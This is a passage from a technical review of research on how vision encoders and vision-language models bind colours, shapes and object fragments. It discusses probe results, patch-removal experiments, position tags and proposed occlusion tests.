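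The task only requires noticing that an intact photograph differs from two synthetic images, so this order does not rank encoders by how well they link fragments. In the classification-trained transformers, accuracy was almost 100% in early layers and fell later, so simple differences between photographs and synthetic textures may be enough to solve the task. DINOv2 does poorly here, although it had the highest scores on ADE20K with the probe of Li, Salehi and colleagues. Li, Wen and colleagues describe the link between this test and Gestalt grouping as correlational.

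### A test with fragments on both sides of an occluder

None of these experiments measures whether an encoder treats a zebra's head and rump as one animal. A model can answer "zebra" from the head alone, and stripes alone could produce a high same-object score for patches on either side of the trunk. A more useful test would keep the same fragments but change the relation between them.

| Picture | Category from one fragment | Head–rump score if the encoder links as people do |
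|---|---|---|
| Trunk between aligned head and rump | Zebra | High |
| Trunk removed, background in the gap | Zebra | Lower |
| Trunk present, rump moved up or down | Zebra | Lower |

The second picture tests whether the occluder matters, as the disc does for the notched square. The third tests whether the outlines need to meet behind the trunk. Moving the rump also changes how far its parts are from the head, so the experimenter would need to choose pairs by grid position, not by body part. If the score were equally high in all three pictures, shared category or nearness would explain it better than linking.

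Nobody appears to have published a test of binding between patches on opposite sides of an occluder at matched distance. Singal did not separate pairs that span a gap from pairs within one fragment, and Li, Salehi and colleagues give only a single illustration, of overlapping deer. ADE20K's occlusion flags could help researchers find suitable photographs. It would be harder to find enough animals visible in separate pieces with another animal of the same kind nearby, which would supply different-object pairs at the same distances.

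## Whether colour and shape stay attached to the right object

Feature binding here means keeping each colour with the right shape. About the simplest test uses two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle and the other of a blue square and a red circle. Both contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so a model that only lists features cannot tell them apart.

### Binding information in bits

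Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a measure of feature binding. They describe each picture with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ records which features are present, and the object code $O$ records which combinations are present. The table gives both codes for A and B, and for two more pictures in which the objects share a colour.

| Picture | $F$: red, blue, square, circle | $O$: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
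|---|---|---|
| A: red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| B: blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| C: red square, red circle | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| D: blue square, blue circle | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Binding information is the amount by which a representation $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the object code:

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If A and B are the only possible pictures and are equally likely, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. A representation that only lists features leaves all of that uncertainty, so its binding information is 0. A representation that identifies the picture has 1 bit of binding information. If a representation always allows a guess with a 90% chance of being right, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the binding information is 0.53 bits.

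Now suppose that all four pictures are equally likely, so $H(O)$ is 2 bits. A list of features identifies C and D and leaves doubt only between A and B, which make up half the cases. The remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the list has 1.5 bits of binding information, or 75% of the total, without pairing any colour with any shape. Huang and colleagues therefore also compute the binding information beyond what the features explain:

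$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

For the feature list, both terms on the right are 1.5 bits, and the result is 0, as it should be.

They estimate these quantities by training probes to predict the object code. A probe's average loss can't fall below $H(O\mid Z)$, so an imperfect probe underestimates the binding information. The estimate of binding information beyond features is less reliable because it subtracts the result of a second probe for features, and it comes out too high if that probe is poor.

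Huang and colleagues also prove that no layer can add binding information, because all of it is already in the pixels and processing can only preserve or lose it. The measure therefore shows how much binding information survives in an encoder, but not how much the encoder has done to join features. A probe may still recover more from a later layer if that layer makes the information easier to extract.

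### One summary vector against all the patches

Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large on pictures that each contained 18 different, non-overlapping objects. The objects came in six colours and six shapes, so many in each picture shared a colour or a shape. They compared the class token, the single vector that summarises the picture, with the full set of patch embeddings from the last layer.

| What the probe reads | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
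|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Class token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Class token | Four-layer network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention with a quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe recovers almost nothing from the class token beyond the list of features. A quadratic probe, which can multiply, does far better, as it did for patch binding. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted quadratic probe that scores "red square" by multiplying a reading for red by a reading for square, using the same reading for red in every red object. It lost only 2.4 bits compared with the unrestricted version. Much of the pairing in the class token therefore has this simple form.

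The patches contain nearly all of the binding information, and the attention probe almost always gives its highest weight to a patch on the right object. But the 92.2% result is less impressive than it seems, because the objects are small and separate. A patch on a red square may show both the colour and part of the outline before the encoder processes it. The encoder then only has to preserve that pairing, which is easier than joining a colour in one patch to a shape that extends over twenty others.

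Harder tests gave lower scores, partly because their probes read only the class token and the average of the patches. CLIP's share of binding information fell as Huang and colleagues increased the numbers of colours and shapes from one to seven each, but it fell much more slowly than the number of possible pairings grew. They also rendered scenes of simple solids from CLEVR, a synthetic dataset, with the camera at different heights. A lower camera makes the solids overlap more, and DINOv2's score beyond features fell from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest.

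Some of that drop may have nothing to do with binding. In one of the low-camera examples, a red cube covers a grey cube almost completely, and an encoder can't represent the pairing of features that are barely visible. Keeping each object's visible area constant while changing what covers it would separate the effect of poor visibility from binding failure.

CLIP did better than DINOv2 on three of the four datasets, although DINOv2 did better in the patch-binding probes on ADE20K. On the coloured shapes, the 336-pixel CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses scored 56.4%, the 224-pixel version 47.7% and DINOv2 41.8%. CLIP's lead might come from its training captions, which often name an object together with its colour, but nobody has tested this.

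### What averaging does to a small object

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) keeps a SigLIP encoder frozen and changes only how a small classifier reads the encoder's patches. Each synthetic picture has one target, a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these share only the target's colour, and others only its shape. The classifier has to name the target's colour and shape.

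They compared four ways of reading the encoder's output: its own summary vector, the plain average of all patches, a learned selector, and the average of the patches in the target's known region. The selector is a single attention step that uses the same learned query for every synthetic picture. It is trained only on the right answers and is not given the target's location.

Each picture also has edited copies in which the target swaps colour, shape or both with other objects. Paired accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier is right about both the original and the copy. The table also includes a test on photographs, described below.

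| Readout of frozen SigLIP | Synthetic clutter | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no image | – | 2.3% |
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Learned selector | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Known target region | 99.3% | 33.0% |
| Guessing | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure of averaging by dilution. Suppose an edit changes the embeddings of $M$ patches out of $N$ and leaves the others nearly as they were. If $\Delta x_i$ is the change in patch $i$ and $\overline{\Delta x}$ is the mean change over the $M$ patches, the average $z$ moves by

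$$\Delta z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta x_i\approx\frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}$$

For an object that covers 4 of the 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5's encoder, $M/N$ is 1/144, or about 0.7%, so averaging shrinks the change by a factor of 144, or 20,736 in squared distance. A selector that puts 80% of its weight on those four patches would move by about $0.8\,\overline{\Delta x}$, which is 115 times as far as the average. The SigLIP encoder here has 729 patches, so averaging dilutes the change slightly more.

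The other objects in the image cause errors that dilution alone can't explain. A classifier can amplify a small change, and when the target appeared alone, accuracy was at least 99.6% with every readout, even though averaging diluted the target just as much. If there are $K$ other objects, each also covers $M$ patches and they vary independently, their combined variance in the average is proportional to $K(M/N)^2$, while the squared change from the target is proportional to $(M/N)^2$. The dilution factor cancels, so the ratio of irrelevant to relevant variation grows with $K$.

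The measurements fit this fairly well. Michalkiewicz and colleagues took the variance caused by changing only the other objects and divided it by the squared change caused by editing the target. For the average of all patches, this ratio rose from 7.0 with 10–19 other objects to 15.4 with 40 or more, but for the selector it stayed at about 0.3.

Swapping features makes matters worse for the average, as pictures A and B show. Suppose each patch embedding is the sum of a colour vector, a shape vector and an extra term $e$ that depends on the combination. If each object covers $M$ patches, the colour and shape vectors add up to the same total in both pictures, and the two averages differ only by

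$$\frac{M}{N}\bigl[e(\text{red},\text{square})+e(\text{blue},\text{circle})-e(\text{blue},\text{square})-e(\text{red},\text{circle})\bigr]$$

If the extra terms are zero, the averages are identical and no classifier can separate them. If the terms are small, a little clutter is enough to hide the difference.

The averaged readout named the target correctly in 45–66% of the unedited pictures but had a paired accuracy of only 3.5%, probably because it relied on how often each colour and shape occurred, which a swap leaves unchanged. A classifier that relies on those counts gives the same answer for the original and edited pictures, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Consistent with this, the averaged readout's accuracy on unedited pictures rose by 28.4 points when the number of decoys with the target's shape went from one to three, while the selector's accuracy hardly changed.

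The results were similar for the 336-pixel CLIP, the type of encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. Paired accuracy was 2.6% with averaging and 99.2% with the selector, so the encoder keeps the colour and shape of a small object together in its patches, even in heavy clutter. But the targets are only about 28 pixels wide, so one or two patches can show both features. The test doesn't establish that the encoder would attach a blanket's colour to the right zebra if the blanket and the zebra's head were ten patches apart.

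### Why scores on photographs stay low

For the test on photographs, Michalkiewicz and colleagues used images containing two objects of the same category in different colours, such as a brown animal above a white one. They asked for the colour of each object and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Here the selector computes its query from the question, so it can select a different part of the image for "the above animal" than for "the below animal". It scored 17.0%, which is about four times the score of either global readout but still low.

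Even with the target's region given, paired accuracy was only 33.0%. If errors on the two questions were independent, that would mean about 57% accuracy on a single question. Michalkiewicz and colleagues mostly blame the data. The boxes and colour labels are noisy, many objects have several colours, and requiring two right answers compounds the errors. This is plausible, but without a human score on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the labels and how much from the encoder.

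The paper also describes this readout inconsistently. In the main text, it averages the full picture's patches inside the box, but in the appendix, the box is cut out of the photograph, enlarged to full size and used as the input. If the 33.0% came from the enlarged cut-out, it measures how well SigLIP handles the object by itself, and the gap between 17.0% and 33.0% doesn't show that the full picture's patches contain colour information that the selector missed.

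### How CLIP can contain the pairing and still ignore it

CLIP matches pictures to captions by comparing a single vector for the picture with a single vector for the caption. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested it on pictures of two objects, each paired with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' features. CLIP picked the correct caption 50–56% of the time on three synthetic datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. It behaved as if the picture and the caption were each an unordered bag of concepts.

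Yet linear probes on the image vector alone could name the colour or other attribute of a given object with 95–99% accuracy. Guessing would score 12–25%, but the proper baseline is higher. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise attributes without associating them with objects, and a probe on its image vectors still reached 66% on CLEVR, against 96% for CLIP. CLIP's probe accuracy also fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects grew, so a single vector seems to record reliably which attribute belongs to which object only when there are few objects. This also fits the linear probe's poor result on DINOv2's class token in pictures with 18 objects.

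In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied how CLIP's image vectors store objects. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging CLIP's vectors over all pictures that contain it. The sum of two such object vectors accounted for 78% of the variation among CLIP's vectors for two-object CLEVR pictures. A linear probe can therefore detect a red cube from the component it adds to the image vector.

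To test this, the researchers subtracted the two object vectors from each picture's vector and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy at recognising objects fell from 96% to 1%. Subtracting only the colour and shape components lowered it to 85%, so the object vectors contain more than separate colour and shape information. The drop to 1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because linear probes rely on differences between averages, which the subtraction removes in any encoder. In an untrained encoder, the same subtraction lowered accuracy from 71% to zero.

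Editing the vectors is a better test. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector, added another's, and checked whether the nearest real picture was the intended one. On CLEVR, this worked in 100% of cases when the two objects in the original picture shared no features, but in 38% when they shared a colour or a shape. The object vectors of a red cube and a red sphere overlap, so removing one probably damages the other. Pictures with repeated features are the hard case for binding, so this result seriously limits the idea that a picture is represented as a sum of object vectors.

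The remaining question is why CLIP's text matching doesn't benefit from the object vectors. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a picture from a list of its objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations that weren't in the training data. The predicted vectors had the right individual features up to 97% of the time, but the right objects at most 17% of the time for images and 21% for captions. CLIP apparently has no simple rule for combining "red" and "square" into "red square", and the result differs from one combination to the next.

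That would explain the failed matching. The captions for A and B contain the same colour and shape words, so the components for those words can't distinguish the two captions. Only the terms specific to each combination of colour and shape can, and they help only if the image and text encoders represent them in the same way. Training does little to encourage this. Koishigarina and colleagues point out that CLIP can do well at its training task by treating captions as bags of words, since few of the wrong captions it has to reject are swapped versions of the right one.

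If the image and text vectors both contain these terms but the terms don't correspond, translating between them should help. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix to transform the text vectors and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on CLEVR's swapped captions rose from 58% to 95%. On the SugarCrepe benchmark's swapped captions for ordinary photographs, it rose less, from 62% to 74%. The team did not set out to test new combinations on CLEVR, and the findings of Uselis and colleagues suggest the method would do worse on those.

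In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that no space with one vector per picture and per caption, compared by their angle, can represent both basic content and attribute binding. However, their definition requires only that the right concepts score higher than the wrong ones, while one step of the proof assumes that they score as high as possible. This stronger assumption forces the vector for two objects to be a plain sum.

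Uselis and colleagues found evidence against the impossibility claim by training models from scratch. Like CLIP, these models compare single vectors by angle. With enough training combinations, they recognised both features and objects almost perfectly, including objects they had never encountered. They needed to train on about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30–40% when there were 2,500 or more. Multiplying a colour vector by a shape vector described their embeddings well, but not CLIP's. The scenes were simple, though. Most of the models received lists of symbols, and the rest received only images of coloured squares with coloured borders.

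### Finding where the failure is

Reading patches instead of a single vector does not automatically fix the matching. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, cut pictures into overlapping crops and captions into phrases such as "black cat", then matched each phrase to its best crop. On rendered scenes with swapped colours, the share of examples in which CLIP matched both pictures and both captions correctly rose from 1.5% to 76.5%. But each crop went through the encoder separately, and a crop that shows one object has no second object whose colour could be confused with the first. The gain therefore doesn't show that the patches of the whole picture contain the pairing of colour and object. For size, the score only reached 4.7%, perhaps because a crop hides the objects needed for comparison.

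*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used patches from the whole picture. It trained a small module to match caption words to the patches of a frozen 336-pixel CLIP, with words competing for patches. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes rose from 62.3% to 65.5%, a gain small enough to be chance. Comparing each word with each patch without training did worse over the whole benchmark than CLIP's usual single comparison of image and caption. Song and colleagues explain that comparing words with patches detects whether something red is present, but "red" can match the same region in both the correct and the swapped caption.

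A wrong answer about colour and shape can therefore have several causes, and comparing readouts of the same frozen encoder narrows them down. If a classifier fails on the average of the patches but succeeds with a selector, the patches contained the pairing and averaging lost it. If it succeeds only when given the target's region, the difficulty is finding the object. If it fails even with the region, the likely cause is the encoder or bad labels. On photographs, the classifier still fails even with the region, and it is not yet clear which of the two is responsible.

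Koishigarina and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5, a complete vision-language model, did poorly in earlier tests at finding, for example, a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. When they trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vector for the same kind of search, accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. LLaVA-1.5 receives CLIP's patch vectors rather than that single image vector, so its failure is weak evidence that the encoder lost track of which colour went with which shape. The connector or the language model may have failed to use that information.

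## What the language model does with an object's patches

Even when the encoder keeps every colour with the right shape, the language model has to pick out the right patches and use them. Researchers have studied this step by removing an object's patches from the language model's input and by swapping internal states between two pictures.

### Replacing an object's patches with an average

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) removed objects from LLaVA-1.5's image embeddings after the encoder and connector had processed the whole picture. They replaced the embeddings of chosen patches with a single average embedding, computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and left the others unchanged. The average represents no particular object, but it resembles the language model's usual input more than a row of zeros would.

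They used COCO photographs that each contained one small object of the target category. A model can guess "keyboard" from a desk and a monitor, so they dropped every picture in which LLaVA-1.5 still identified the object after they covered it with noise. They asked the model to describe each remaining picture and to say whether the object was present. For another 100 pictures, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong after the replacement.

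| Patches replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Patches with most influence on a "yes" | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Register tokens here are background patches with unusually large embeddings, which some researchers think store a summary of the whole picture. Removing them had little effect, as did removing 40 random patches. The information about a small object is therefore mostly in the patches at and around its position in the grid.

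The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 70%, comes from removing the adjacent patches as well as the object's own. When only the object's own patches were removed, two thirds of the descriptions still mentioned the object. The encoder's attention had already mixed information between patches, so the adjacent patches probably contained some of the information in the object's patches.

Every LLaVA-1.5 percentage for the description and yes/no tests is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they come from about 40 pictures, not the 4,318 that passed the filters. A sample that small is still enough to show a difference from random patches, but the true rate behind the 33% could easily be as low as 21% or as high as 49%.

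Neo and colleagues also stopped the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours in any layer. The model kept 67% of its performance on the open questions. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

### Naming, locating and relating objects

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) extended the test to a newer model, InternVL3.5, and to a second task. The models had to name an object by listing everything in the picture, or locate it by giving the coordinates of a box around it. The locating score is the average success rate at three levels of overlap with the true box.

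To rule out guesses from context, the researchers also made a copy of each picture in which an inpainting program had replaced the object with plausible background. They kept 2,248 objects that all three models identified in the original but not in the copy. (The filter presumably used an easier question, since LLaVA-1.5-7B names only 58% of these objects in its lists.)

| Patches replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B: name / locate | LLaVA-1.5-13B: name / locate | InternVL3.5-8B: name / locate |
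|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% / 35.3% | 65.3% / 47.0% | 83.3% / 72.6% |
| Object's interior only | 55.3% / 31.7% | 65.5% / 43.7% | 81.9% / 72.4% |
| Whole object | 19.4% / 5.9% | 31.4% / 7.4% | 33.2% / 11.3% |
| Object and a one-patch border | 11.3% / 0.7% | 15.1% / 0.6% | 23.7% / 3.8% |
| Random patches, similar number | 56.6% / 35.1% | 63.9% / 45.3% | 83.0% / 70.5% |
| Register tokens | 59.5% / 35.1% | 65.0% / 46.5% | 83.4% / 72.6% |

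Removing an object's interior patches, roughly a third of its total, has little effect. The model can still name the object and mark its extent from the remaining rim. Nobody removed the rim and kept the interior, so it is unclear whether the rim is special or any large part of the object would be enough.

InternVL3.5 still named 20.7% of the objects when a border two patches wide was removed along with each object's patches. Given the inpainting filter, the model is unlikely to have identified these objects from context alone. The encoder is a more likely source of the information, because it processed the intact picture before the removal and could have spread information about the object to distant patches.

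Schaumlöffel and colleagues then copied randomly chosen object patches into the ring around the object. The predicted boxes grew to match, by one or two patches, although the added patches were in no sensible order. In both LLaVA models, shuffling the patches within the object hardly changed the boxes. The researchers call this containerization, meaning that the model draws its box around whatever region contains patches of the object, however they are arranged.

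The account fits InternVL3.5 less well. Shuffling patches within the object cut its locating score from 72.6% to 37.7%, a drop the paper counts as slight. Naming held up better. Even after all the visual input was shuffled, the three models named 62%, 67% and 81% of the objects. The language model can evidently name an object without information about which of its patches were neighbours.

Saying how two objects relate depends even less on their patches. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, asked models whether a target object was, for example, left of or behind a reference object. (This is not the team that built LLaVA-1.5.) They used 614 photographs of household objects and replaced one object's patches at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the clearest result:

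| Patches replaced | Locates target | Locates reference | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and border | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and border | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

Replacing the same number of patches as in the third row, but choosing them at random, left the relation score at 94.5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's stable score tells us little, because the model was already at about chance before any patches were removed, scoring 24.8% on four-option questions. The 13-billion-parameter version started at 40.2%.

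Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs a rough layout of the objects, but not their exact boundaries, to relate them. That seems right, but their test leaves a clue about where an object was. Replacing a mug's embeddings with identical average ones leaves a mug-shaped block, and the model could answer "left" from the block's position. The random replacements are scattered, so they don't mark a location. Using embeddings from the inpainted copy of the picture instead of the average ones would remove this clue.

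Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they blocked information from flowing from the objects' positions to the text in every layer, relation accuracy fell much further, almost to chance in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The answer apparently depends on information at those positions, even if the original content is gone.

### Why removal cannot show that the pieces were joined

Suppose a model never joins any patches. Each patch of a zebra, by itself, gives a 20% chance of producing the word "zebra", independently of the others. With $n$ patches left, the chance of naming the animal is

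$$P(n)=1-(1-0.2)^n$$

Suppose each patch of a zebra independently had a 20% chance of making the model say "zebra". With 12 patches, the model would say the word 93% of the time. Removing half of them would lower this only to 74%, removing all of them would lower it to zero, and removing patches elsewhere would have no effect. The naming experiments found broadly this pattern, so they show where information about the object is but not that the model represents the patches as one thing. Context makes the results even harder to interpret, since a savanna and a second zebra can suggest the word when no patch of the first zebra remains.

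Bounding boxes are better evidence because they depend on the extent of the whole object. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues used pictures with only one object of the queried category, so grouping patches by category would give the same box as grouping them by individual object.

A test that removes one fragment of an object at a time could distinguish between the two. For example, an image could show two zebras, A and B, behind one tree trunk, with both heads visible on the left and both rumps on the right. Only A's head is raised, and the two rumps are equally far from it. The experimenter would ask for a box around the zebra with the raised head, then remove one rump from the language model's input.

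| Patches removed | Box if the model joins A's fragments | Box if it gathers nearby zebra patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spans A's head and rump | Spans parts of both animals |
| A's rump | Shrinks to A's head | Shrinks |
| B's rump | Does not change | Shrinks |
| As many background patches | Does not change | Does not change |

A model that treats the head as the whole animal would draw a small box around the head, and removing the rump would not change it. Asking the model to name the animal would be a poor test, because the head or the rump alone is enough to identify a zebra.

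The experimenter should also erase the same rump from the photograph before it reaches the encoder. If the encoder has already added information about A's rump to A's head patches, removing the rump patches after the encoder will leave some of that information behind. Comparing the two removals would show how much of the joining happens in the encoder and how much in the language model. None of the three removal studies separates an object's fragments in this way.

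### Tags that select an object by its position

When a picture contains several objects, the language model has to select the patches of one of them. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that the model does this with tags that record where an object is, regardless of what it looks like. They call these tags position IDs.

In their main task, a model sees, say, a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and has to continue the text "This image contains a red square and a". Assouel and colleagues describe three stages, which in Qwen2-VL occur in successive layers of the language model:

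1. At the words "red square", attention heads mostly in layers 12–16 find the matching patches and copy their tag, "left".
2. At the end of the prompt, heads in layers 18 and 19 choose the tag of the object that the text has not mentioned, "right".
3. Heads in layers 20–27 use "right" to find patches, and copy "blue" and "circle" from them.

The evidence comes from edits as well as from reading the states. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in the first version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, swapped the tags of two objects inside the attention keys. They first computed the average difference between the keys at positions A and B over many pictures:

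$$D=\mathbb{E}\,[k_B-k_A],\qquad k_A'=k_A+D,\qquad k_B'=k_B-D$$

Colours and shapes varied from picture to picture, so they average out of $D$, leaving mostly position. When the researchers edited the layers that retrieve features, the model answered with the other object's colour 93–99% of the time. Editing only earlier layers worked far less well.

The 2026 version extends the work to seven models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. On realistic computer-generated pictures of two animals, editing the tags at any of the three stages switched the answer at least 79% of the time in every model. This result uses the best strength and number of heads for each model, so a fixed setting would probably do worse. Tags estimated in the description task also improved answers to questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object, so the model reuses them across tasks.

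*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such tags in any model with position encoding. Suppose the embedding at position $p$ is a content part $s$ plus a position part $P\psi(p)$, and a head attends only to the patch that shows the object. The head then adds $W_OW_V(s+P\psi(p))$ to the object's word, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are its value and output matrices. Subtracting the average over all positions of the same object leaves

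$$M\bigl(\psi(p)-\bar\psi\bigr),\qquad M=W_OW_VP$$

The tag no longer depends on the object's content, so any object at the same position gets the same tag. But the argument assumes that attention has already found the object and that the object fits in a single patch. It explains why a position tag is available, but not why all patches of one zebra should have the same tag.

The edits don't answer that question either. They select between whole objects in different places, much as the encoder's attention addresses do, so they don't show whether the head and rump of a partly hidden zebra would share a tag.

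### One swap and its three possible answers

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked where this order information comes from. One of their experiments illustrates how such a swap works.

One picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, with the prompt "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", so the right answer is red. A second picture shows brown, grey and black squares, and its prompt is about the square to the right of the grey one, so the right answer is black. The researchers run the model on both. Then, at one layer, they copy the internal state at the last word of the second prompt into the same place in the first run and let that run continue.

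| Answer after the copy | What the copied state contributed | Layers of Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Nothing that changes the answer | 0–19 |
| Blue | "The third square" | 20–22 |
| Black | The colour itself | 23–27 |

The answer "blue" is informative because the second picture contains no blue and the first prompt isn't about the right-hand square. The model can only answer "blue" if the copied state encodes which square to select and the model then looks up that square's colour in the first picture. The three phases appeared in all five models that Cui and colleagues tested, and they closely match the last two of Assouel's stages.

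### Order information in the encoder

Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the connector's output to tell whether a patch belonged to the left, middle or right object. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. They also labelled whole strips of the background "left", "middle" or "right", in line with the objects.

A probe that has learned to detect columns would produce these strips, because it has to give every patch one of three labels and would label the background by column too. The layer-by-layer results support this explanation. In Gemma-3-4b, whose SigLIP encoder adds position vectors at the input, the strips were present before the first attention layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which supplies position only inside attention, the probe's accuracy started at chance and rose to 91% by layer 5 and 100% by layer 10.

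Another test separates an object's order in a row from its place in the frame. The researchers drew the same row of three squares in two positions, so that the right-hand square of one row occupied the same spot as the left-hand square of the other. A probe that uses only the place in the frame can classify the other four squares correctly but must guess on the two that share a spot, so it can score at most about 83% on average. Gemma's probe scored 81% at layer 0 and 99% at layer 10, and Qwen2-VL's went from 23% to almost 100%. The encoders therefore add information about an object's position relative to the others within about ten layers.

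They also keep the absolute position. A probe trained on one row and tested on the other did badly, with at most 10% accuracy in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL.

To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right sides of a picture's visual embeddings with those of a second picture. They chose the second picture so that the colours stayed in place and only the order information changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares alone did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with their background strips reliably changed it in every language-model layer up to 24.

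The second edit is much larger. The picture is 12 by 12 visual embeddings, each square covers four of them, and each strip is four columns wide. If the strips run from top to bottom, the edit replaces 96 of the 144 embeddings, while editing only the squares replaces eight. Even so, the result shows that the background also indicates the layout, which helps to explain why Qwen2.5-VL could still relate objects whose patches Liu and colleagues had removed, and why removing the border as well did more harm.

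It also seems to contradict Assouel and colleagues, who changed answers by editing only the objects' patches. But they changed the keys in many of the layers that look up features, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the squares' embeddings at one layer. Later layers could then restore the original order from the untouched background.

The language model can also produce order information itself. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's embedding with one from a picture in which that square stood alone in the middle, and replaced the background with an empty one. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. In this condition, exchanging the squares alone did switch the answer, in layers 11–20. They conclude that the encoder is the main source of order information and the language model is a backup. Pixtral-12B is an exception because its language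 model appears to produce most of the order information. It answered only 55–63% of these simple questions correctly.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5. Their probes could recover a patch's row and column from early encoder layers but hardly at all from the last. The probes worked again in the language model, best around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They infer that the language model rebuilds the positions. The two findings can both be true if the last encoder layers keep only enough information to distinguish left, middle and right, but not the exact column. The encoders also differ, so how much position information comes from the encoder and how much from the language model may vary between models.

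### Errors in pictures with many objects

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) linked some failures in vision-language models to binding. The models did badly at tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects or finding one among many, and did worse when the picture held more objects or the objects shared features. People make similar mistakes when they have too little time to attend to each object in turn.

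The position tags are also weaker when objects share features. Assouel and Campbell's team found that the tags were harder to read from the language model's states when a grid reused a few colours and shapes than when every object had distinctive features. This was true both where the prompt named an object and where the model had to choose the next one.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely cause. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects that share a colour or a shape have partly similar embeddings, so when the model searches for a green T, its attention also goes to red Ts and green Ls. If the retrieval stage gathers tags from several objects, it produces a blurred tag.

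In 2026, the extent of these failures varies by task. Newer models have nearly eliminated them for relations between two different objects. Cui and colleagues tested models on COCO photographs and counted an answer only if it was right with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Correct on two-object relations |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 52.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.0% |
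| Pixtral-12B | 90.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.6% |

Crowded pictures are harder for vision-language models. With 16 objects built from four colours and four shapes, Qwen2-VL-7B described the missing one correctly 59% of the time, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinctive. Huang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that models still do noticeably worse when scenes are cluttered or objects share features, but they cite experiments from 2023 to 2025. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how often those models confuse objects.

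### Whether stronger tags repair the errors

If weak tags cause errors, strengthening the tags should reduce them. In the crowded grids, Assouel, Campbell and Webb replaced the layer-18 state at the end of the prompt with an average state from the easier grids that had the target in the same position. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with 16, closing about half the gap to the easier grids' scores.

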